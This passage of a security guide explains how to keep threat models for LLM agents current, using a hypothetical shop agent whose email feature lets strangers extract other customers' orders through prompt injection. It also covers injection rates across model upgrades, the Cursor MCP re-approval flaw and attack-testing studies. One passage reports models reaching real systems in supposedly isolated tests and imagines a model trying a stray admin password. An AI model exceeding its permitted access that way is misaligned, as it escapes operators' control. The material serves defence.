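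In the second release, the developer added order lookup for logged-in customers. The tool took the customer's identity from the login, so someone who tricked the agent could retrieve only their own orders.

In the third release, the agent began reading the shop's mailbox and sending replies. Customers don't log in to send an email, so the developer let the lookup tool accept an order number that the model found in the message. Customers do quote their order numbers, and the new code worked as intended.

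| Release | Text an attacker can write | Private data within reach | Where the output can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help pages | The visitor's own messages | None | The same visitor |
| 2. Order lookup | The customer's own messages | That customer's orders | The same customer |
| 3. Email | Any email to the shop | Every order | Any email address |

A stranger could now write to the shop, get the agent to look up a series of order numbers and receive other customers' names and addresses. The agent had gained all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The threat model failed because it relied on an unwritten assumption that whoever sends text to the agent has logged in and is the only person who sees the reply. That assumption had been true only because the website was the one way to reach the agent.

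An ordinary code review could easily have missed the problem, because the danger came from the combination of features. The reviewer of the third release would have seen a function that reads email, a function that sends it and a small extension to the lookup tool, each working as described. Microsoft similarly observes that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

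The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tools make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. The path in the third release ran through three tools (read email, look up order, send email), and an eleventh tool adds 45 new groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, and the team can rule many out by noting whether each tool brings in outsiders' text, reads private data or sends anything out. But a reviewer who examines only the new tool will not consider any of the combinations.

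Other changes by the team are even harder for a reviewer to see. Leath and Huang mention a developer who edits the system prompt to improve performance and another who enables a new memory store. The prompt edit looks like a change of wording, but it may remove a sentence that had been preventing some bad tool calls. With the memory store, the team can no longer assume that an attack ends when the run ends. If someone widens the agent's database permissions through an administrator's web page, the change may never appear in the code.

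Developers who use coding agents may notice even less. Christian Frichot, in the newsletter of threatcl, which makes threat-modelling software, argues that these agents now make many design decisions, such as which library to use or where to put a new entry point. An engineer then reviews choices that nobody consciously made. Each change can look reasonable even as the application's overall design changes in ways nobody chose. This is a practitioner's opinion, without measurements, but the shop's three releases could have happened this way.

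### When a supplier updates the model

A newer model usually does its work better, so a developer might expect it to resist attacks at least as well as the old one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 to succeed Opus 4.7, and it scored higher on nearly all of the company's capability tests. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as somewhat less robust to prompt injection. These are the success rates of attacks on the two models with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first:

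| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, up to 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, one attempt, with safeguards | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, one attempt, with safeguards | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Browser, one attempt, with safeguards | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The safeguards are mainly probes that monitor for injections, and Anthropic says in its summary that they close the gap between the models in practice. The detailed results support this only in part. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor in the browser test, but it still did worse in coding and much worse when operating a graphical interface. Anthropic considers the coding result an acceptable trade-off for fewer false alarms.

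These comparisons are inexact. The graphical interface test had only 14 cases, and the browser test favoured the newer model because the testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. Still, a company whose agent browses the web and one whose agent clicks through desktop software could draw opposite conclusions about the same upgrade. The next release can also improve security after an earlier one weakened it. Two months later, Opus 5 matched or outperformed Opus 4.8 across the agentic safety tests, and Anthropic reported the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection.

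Other evidence points the same way:

- Zang, in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, reports that a customer's agent resisted 94% of injections with GPT-4o and 71% after an upgrade to GPT-4.1. The share that succeeded thus rose from 6% to 29%. Zang attributes this to GPT-4.1's more literal way of following instructions, including injected ones. He works for Promptfoo, which makes testing software, and this was its own test of a single agent.
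- Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the same two kinds of jailbreak on three Anthropic models. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the later Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Most of the last increase came from single persuasive messages, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise.
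- *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found meaningful differences between dated versions of the same OpenAI models, above all GPT-3.5 Turbo, when it tested them with 16 attacks. Heavily compressed copies of open models also appeared more vulnerable. A hosting company that compresses a model to save memory could therefore change its security while keeping its name.

These studies measure different things, and jailbreak results may not carry over to injections. But they agree with earlier work, cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), that found updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently make them more robust. A test of one model therefore can't be assumed to describe its successor. In the shop's code, the upgrade changes one line, the model name. Some providers also offer a general name that always points to their latest version, so the model can change without a code change to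 review.

A supplier can also change a connector or a tool description, and changing the description effectively edits the shop's prompt. If the parcel company added an instruction to include the customer's full address in every tracking request, the agent might send out more data even though the shop's code hadn't changed.

### The Cursor approval flaw

Asking a person to approve each connector can solve this problem only if the approval applies to what the connector does. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Developers who share a project can also share its MCP configuration, which lists the tools available to the assistant and the commands that start them. Cursor asked each user to approve an entry the first time it appeared.

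In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor tied a user's approval of a command to the name of the command's entry. If someone later changed the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command on the user's machine without asking again.

An attacker first needed permission to edit the shared project, or some other way to change files on the user's machine. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and, as of August 2025, listed no known exploitation. Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space.

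A reviewer could have seen the altered command in the project's files, but would have had to know that Cursor would run it without asking. Most people would have assumed that the approval step covered this. Even the corrected version compares only the configuration. If an entry contains just a remote server's address, the server's owner can rewrite its tool descriptions without changing the entry. Requiring approval even for an added space also adds to approval fatigue.

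### When attackers and models become more capable

A threat model can become wrong even if nobody changes the application. Opus 4.8 had a near-zero attack success rate on Anthropic's earlier browser test. Anthropic then had professional testers look for new attacks on more complex web pages. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, 31.5% of those attempts succeeded against the same model. The harder pages may account for some of the increase. A "near zero" figure recorded in a developer's threat model after the earlier test would have applied only to the older attacks.

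OpenAI had a similar experience with Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. After the discovery of a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI released an update with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Developers who run their own agents have to find out about such attacks for themselves, because new attacks can appear when the code hasn't changed, and reviewing code changes won't reveal them.

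The number of attempts can also grow. Microsoft notes that a one-in-a-million interaction may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide. Suppose one email in 10,000 leads the shop's agent to make a serious mistake. At 1,000 emails a month, this happens about once every ten months, and the team might rate it as unlikely. At 100,000 emails, it happens about ten times a month. Microsoft therefore advises teams to set priorities by the severity of the harm and to use likelihood only to choose the response.

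A more capable model can make an old weakness dangerous. The shop might have left an administrator's password in a folder that the agent can read, assuming the model would never use it. A later model might try the password when an ordinary lookup fails, even if no attacker prompts it to.

AI developers made a related mistake with their own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests that Anthropic and a partner wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. Google and Meta described similar misconfigured tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Anthropic concluded that a test environment can look low-risk because everything in it is fictional, and that developers must change their threat modelling as AI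 models become more capable.

### Which parts of a threat model last

Frichot argues that "threat models change more slowly than code," which seems to count against frequent revision. In his example, the flow of data into a payment service stays basically the same, whoever writes the next change. If he is right, a team that builds a careful threat model before launch should be able to rely on it for a long time.

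He is right about much of the document. The shop will still want to protect its money and its customers' addresses next year, and STRIDE's six categories will still apply. Limits enforced in code, such as the $100 cap on refunds, also still work after a model upgrade, a rewritten prompt or a new attack.

In conventional software, building a new path between a customer's message and the order database usually takes a visible amount of work. In an agent, a developer can create one by adding one entry to the tool list, because the model can pass any tool's result to any other tool. A small code change can therefore alter the architecture substantially.

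| Part of the shop's threat model | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| What the shop protects | Years, unless a new tool brings in a new kind of data |
| Who might attack | Years, unless the agent gets a new entrance such as a mailbox |
| Limits enforced in code | As long as every call still passes the enforcement point |
| Paths between tools | Until someone adds a tool or widens a permission |
| Who can write the text that the agent reads | Until a page, connector or memory store gains a new author |
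| How often injections succeed | Until the model changes or attackers improve |

Trail of Bits makes a similar division. It warns that a threat model can document only the risks present when the team assessed the system. It recommends keeping the trust zones, the connections between them, the possible attackers and the assumptions up to date during development. The team can leave out connections between individual components, which removes much of the work. Frichot himself wants threat modelling to be lighter and more continuous.

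Design decisions also affect how quickly the threat model goes out of date. If strangers can't get Maria's address only because the model usually declines to send it, a new model or a new attack could remove that protection at any time. If the order lookup returns only the verified sender's own orders, the protection survives both. The team then needs to reconsider it only when someone changes the lookup, how the shop verifies senders, or the ways to reach the order database.

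## Keeping a threat model current

A team can reconsider a control at the right time only if it notices that a fact behind the control has changed. In the shop's third release, the developer knew about the new mailbox but had no reason to open a document written for the website. The remedy is to tie the document to the events that could make it wrong:

1. Keep the threat model as a text file in the same repository as the code, so that each release has its own version of both.
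2. Write each threat as a separate entry, with the assumptions that its control depends on and a named owner.
3. Give each assumption a test that fails when the assumption becomes false. If no such test is possible, set a date for the owner to check it by hand.
4. List the events that require a review. Where software can detect the event, have it block the release until the owner has reviewed the entry.
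5. Record the result, including the reason for accepting any risk that remains.

Trail of Bits recommends a similar routine, in which a responsible person investigates each significant change and documents its security effects before the team merges it into the main code.

### Events that require a review

Trail of Bits asks whether a change adds a component, a trust zone, a kind of attacker or a connection that crosses a trust boundary. These questions suit changes the team makes itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *It's Time to Make Cloud Threat Modeling Continuous* (2025) also covers changes in permissions, changes by suppliers, incidents, and new AI models or tools. For a new model, it tells the team to gather the system card, prompts and list of tools, then list the threats, safeguards and planned tests. It also suggests periodic reviews, for example every quarter for the most important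 systems.

*Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) advises reviewing a threat model in response to events outside the company, such as a prominent incident involving another product or an attack becoming common because someone has automated it.

For the shop, the list might be:

| Event | What the owner checks | How the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or new argument for an old one | Paths from outsiders' text to private data or payments | The tool list in the code changes |
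| New data source | Who can write the text | The code changes, or the website's editor reports it |
| Wider permission | What a deceived agent could now reach | A nightly script compares permissions with the recorded ones |
| New model version | Injection rate and ordinary performance | The model name in the code changes, or the provider announces it |
| Changed tool description | Whether the tool now asks for more data | Software compares it with the approved copy |
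| Incident or near miss | Whether any entry covered it | Logs and staff reports |
| Newly published attack | Whether it works on the shop's agent | A named person reads security news each week |

The shop has to keep its own copies of tool descriptions because public records may not show when one changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 37,160 version changes across 8,900 MCP servers. The registry it studied keeps versions of a server's general description, packages and addresses, but not of its tool definitions. The shop's software can compare each description with the approved copy whenever it connects, and withhold the tool if they differ. However, this comparison won't detect a supplier changing what a tool does without changing its description.

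David C matched his advice on prompt injection to a technical specification, TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI. In December 2025 a European Standard, EN 304 223, succeeded it. In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Analyse threats and manage security risks | Shall |
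| Review and update the threat model regularly | Should |
| Do threat modelling for risks from a new or changed setting, at any stage | Shall |
| Assess the AI-specific risks of an external component | Shall |
| Run evaluations again on a released model before using it | Shall |
| Treat a major system update as a new model version and test its security again | Should |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts | Should |

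A company that reviews its threat model every January but ignores new settings between reviews does not meet the standard. A newly published attack changes no setting, so it triggers only the general duty to manage risks. The standard also defines threat modelling as part of design and development, which fits poorly with the requirement to do it at any stage.

### A complete entry for the order lookup

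Suppose the shop had written this entry for its second release, when logged-in customers could ask about their orders in the website's chat window:

```
id:             T-07
threat:         a sender obtains another customer's order record
at stake:       names, addresses and purchase histories
attacker:       a logged-in customer
path:           chat -> model -> order lookup -> model -> chat
assumption 1:   everyone who can cause a lookup has logged in
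assumption 2:   only the person who sent the message sees the reply
control:        the lookup takes the customer's identity from the login
test 1:         every entrance that can reach the lookup requires a login
test 2:         every reply goes to the session that sent the message
test 3:         a stub replaces the model and always requests another
                customer's order; the lookup returns 0 records
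                through every entrance
accepted risk:  someone with a customer's password can read that
                customer's orders, as on the rest of the website
review when:    an entrance, a destination, a lookup argument or a
                database permission changes
owner:          Dana, who maintains the order database
last reviewed:  release 2
```

The stub in test 3 simulates a model that an attacker completely controls, so the result doesn't depend on which model the shop uses or how well that model resists injections. The test runs quickly and costs almost nothing.

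When the developer submits the third release, with email and a lookup that accepts any order number, the following happens:

1. The tool list and the lookup's arguments have changed, so the build stops and names entry T-07.
2. Dana works through Trail of Bits' questions. The mailbox is a new component, anyone with an email address is a new attacker, and a reply to any address is a new connection across a trust boundary.
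3. Test 1 fails because the mailbox requires no login. Test 2 fails because replies go to an email address instead of a session. In test 3, an email from an unknown address arrives, the stub requests order 1047, and the lookup returns the record.
4. The developer changes the design. The lookup now takes the customer's identity from the verified sender, and the reply tool can write only to that sender's address. People who write from an unknown address receive a link to log in.
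5. Dana rewrites the entry. It now assumes that the shop verifies senders correctly, and a new test submits an email with a forged "from" line and expects a rejection. She also records that someone who controls a customer's mailbox could read that customer's orders.

The shop still gets its email service, and strangers can no longer use it to collect addresses.

Test 3 catches the problem only if it reads the list of entrances from the application's configuration. If the developer had hard-coded "chat" in the test, it would have passed without checking the mailbox. Tests also can't reveal a threat that nobody has written down, such as thousands of long emails that use up the month's model budget. The owner still has to ask what else could go wrong, even when every test passes.

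### Comparing threat models between releases

Software can also derive a threat model from the code and compare it with the previous one. Ravindra's USENIX talk, *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling*, describes a method that reads an application's code, infrastructure and configuration. It compares entry points, trust boundaries, privileges and flows of sensitive data instead of individual lines of code. Ravindra wants to catch changes that affect security but don't introduce a conventional vulnerability.

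For the shop's third release, the comparison might look like this, with `+` for an addition and `~` for a change:

```
+ entrance:      email, no login
+ destination:   any email address
~ order lookup:  identity from login -> order number from model
+ path:          email -> model -> order lookup -> model -> any address
```

The last line shows the dangerous combination in one place.

Leath and Huang built a similar comparison into their scanner, TITO. It runs on every pull request (a proposed set of code changes) and can block the merge if it finds a threat above a chosen severity. It lists only threats that are new or changed, because developers stop paying attention when the same findings appear each time.

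This design misses any flaw present in both versions, so the first version needs a full review. A severity threshold can also let problems accumulate. In Leath and Huang's sample agent, four medium-severity findings together showed that nothing checked the data between the user and the database. If four separate pull requests had each added one of these, a rule that blocked only high-severity threats would have passed them all. Comparing each release with the last one that a person fully reviewed would show the accumulated change.

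Comparing files also misses changes outside the code and cannot show whether the team intended a change. Neither Ravindra's abstract nor Leath and Huang's article gives a detection rate, so it is unclear how many dangerous changes these tools would catch.

### Threat models written by language models

A language model can draft the entries, but little evidence shows how accurate its drafts are. The blog post *threat modeling with llms* reports one of the few measurements. For general threats, the system it describes had a recall of 0.86, meaning it found 86% of the real threats, and a precision of 0.46, meaning 46% of the threats it listed were real. If the shop's application had 20 real threats, such a system would find about 17 of them and also list about 20 false ones.

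People checked information during the process, so these figures do not measure what a model can do alone. The paper argues that missing a real threat is usually worse than reporting a false one. That is reasonable for a first review, but a tool that is wrong half the time would soon annoy developers if it ran on every change.

*Auspex* (2025) asked eight experts to rate threat models generated by its system, and they mostly agreed that the threats were realistic. But ratings of the listed threats give little information about those the system missed. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could assign threats to the right STRIDE categories, using only six threats. It reports that current understanding of how well language models do this work is limited.

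For now, an LLM can reasonably suggest threat model entries for the owner to accept or reject, but it should not be able to delete entries or mark them as resolved.

### Repeating attack tests

A stub cannot test an assumption about the model itself, such as the shop's estimate that its model follows fewer than 1 in 200 injected instructions. The shop needs regression tests for this, which repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something. It can save every attack that once worked and a set of honest emails, and run them all after each change to the model, the prompt or the tools. It needs the honest emails because a model that refused every request would pass the attack tests. The tests should use a copy of the application with a fake payment service.

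Small tests can miss a real weakness. A model that follows 1 in 20 injections still has about an 8% chance of resisting 50 independent attempts (0.95^50). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the shop's figure of 1 in 200, the shop would need 598 attempts, all of which fail, since 0.995^598 is just under 5%.

Those attempts also have to be representative. Running one email 598 times would show how often the model follows that email, but little about how it responds to others. Because fixed tests were so misleading in Nasr and colleagues' study, someone other than the developers should hold back a few attacks for the final test, and a person or a program should sometimes revise the attacks to work against the current version.

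### Why a count of attacks does not measure coverage

A supplier may advertise that it has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether more attacks make better training material. The study used two published programs that train a model to write injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

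The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B on each set, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set in 11.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and with supervised training, which teaches the model to copy correct runs. They also built their own attack program, which earns an extra reward for finding new techniques. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most effective attack succeeded:

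| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE's set of 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B was the largest and gave the best results. A large set is therefore not harmful in itself, but a set's size did not predict how well it protected the model.

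According to the researchers, an attack program that finds a working technique keeps reusing it in new words. RL-Hammer has an optional reward for variety, but its developers found that the program could earn it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues used language models to identify the recurring techniques in each set of attacks. The models then graded, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained attacks from outside the set. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

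This does not prove that RL-Hammer's smaller set was more varied than PISmith's. Nobody has checked the grades against human judgement, and the researchers do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed only 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the other copy, so it may have resisted some attacks because it was less capable.

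The sample of 40 tasks is also small. In three of the four rows, RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 tasks has a rough 95% confidence interval of −1 to 41 percentage points, if the two results are independent. He and colleagues also chose these tasks because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

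The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that variety matters more than quantity in training. The case for variety in testing is simpler, because if all 7,132 attacks used one technique, they would not show how a system handles any other.

The shop could measure coverage with a grid. The rows would list the places where an attacker's text can enter, such as customers' emails, product reviews and the parcel company's results. The columns would list what an attacker might want, such as a false refund, another customer's address or a wasted budget. The shop should test every cell, since a thousand attacks in one leave the others untested, and try several techniques in each.

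Public benchmarks leave similar gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into 507 types and compared them with six benchmarks. None covered any of the 27 types that disrupt a service. A good score on these benchmarks would not measure the shop's exposure to emails designed to use up its budget.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking a supplier how many distinct techniques it tested, how the agent performed against an attacker given hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its work.

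### Failed calls as an early warning

Developers can use the application's logs to find a wrong assumption before an attack succeeds. David C advises them to work out what normal use looks like and log enough to recognise departures from it. The logs may include the model's full input and output, its tool calls and its requests to other systems. Because attackers will probably need to refine an attack, he regards failed calls as a possible early sign of one.

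Suppose one sender's emails lead the shop's agent to request refunds of $400, $150 and $101 within an hour, then to look up two orders that belong to other people. The enforcement point refuses all five calls, so the shop loses nothing. But honest customers rarely trigger a sequence like this, and the sender may be looking for the refund limit. The software could set aside further emails from that address and alert Dana. She would check whether similar emails had led to calls that the policy allowed, revise the relevant threat model entry and add the emails to the regression tests.

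A single refusal means much less, since Maria would cause one by writing from her work address. The shop could alert Dana only when one sender gets several different refusals or the overall refusal rate rises. A rise just after a model update could also mean the new model makes more mistakes.

Failed calls reveal only some attacks. When the model ignores an injection, it makes no call for the enforcement point to refuse, and the attempt appears only in the logged input. A false claim for a $40 kettle produces a successful call. An attacker with many accounts can also spread attempts across them. The shop should also read a sample of ordinary emails and compare refunds with returned goods.

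ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing the logs for anomalies. The logs need their own entry in the threat model because they contain customers' messages and addresses. If the shop uses a language model to summarise the logs, that model should have no tools, because it will process text written by attackers.

### Cost, evidence and a minimum version

A small team that changes its software every day cannot hold a security review for every change. With a list of events that trigger a review, it can skip most changes, because they add no tool, permission or source of text. If the shop made 60 changes a month and five needed a 30-minute review, the reviews would take two and a half hours a month. These numbers are hypothetical, but a team can count its own from a month of past changes.

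Review fatigue is harder to avoid. A developer in a hurry can pass the build check by just changing the date in the file. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) interviewed 11 practitioners, and eight had some way of keeping threat models up to date. Some participants did the work only as a formality, to move a system to the next stage. Automated tools can make this worse. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, far more than most teams would read carefully. Tests are harder to treat as a formality than signatures, because someone has to make a failing test pass or visibly remove it.

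Evidence that continuous threat modelling reduces security incidents is lacking. The Cloud Security Alliance claims that its process materially reduces misconfigurations, and Leath and Huang say that developers add more checks once they see the threats each change introduces. Neither source publishes measurements, and Leath and Huang are describing their own tool. A fair comparison would be difficult because serious incidents are rare and companies that maintain their threat models probably take other precautions too. The case for the practice rests on known ways that old assumptions fail, as with the shop's unverified mailbox. This justifies cheap measures, but not an expensive programme.

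The Cloud Security Alliance says a team can begin in 30 minutes with cards. It writes at least one card each for a threat, a vulnerability, a control, an asset and an impact, then places related cards together. For an agent, a minimum version could fit on one page:

- a list of tools, noting which ones bring in outsiders' text, read private data, send data out or spend money
- the five assumptions whose failure would cost the most, each with an owner
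- a stub test for every tool that can pay, disclose or delete something
- a build rule that stops a release when the tools, permissions or model name change, until the owner has checked the page
- half an hour each month to read refused calls and news of attacks

In a team of two, the person who makes a change may also have to review it. Trail of Bits, which sells design reviews, suggests bringing in a reviewer who has security knowledge and is new to the design. The advice is sound for a change that adds an entry point or a new way to send data out.

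A team that can adopt only one item should probably choose the stub test, because it would have failed in the shop's third release even if nobody had opened the threat model.
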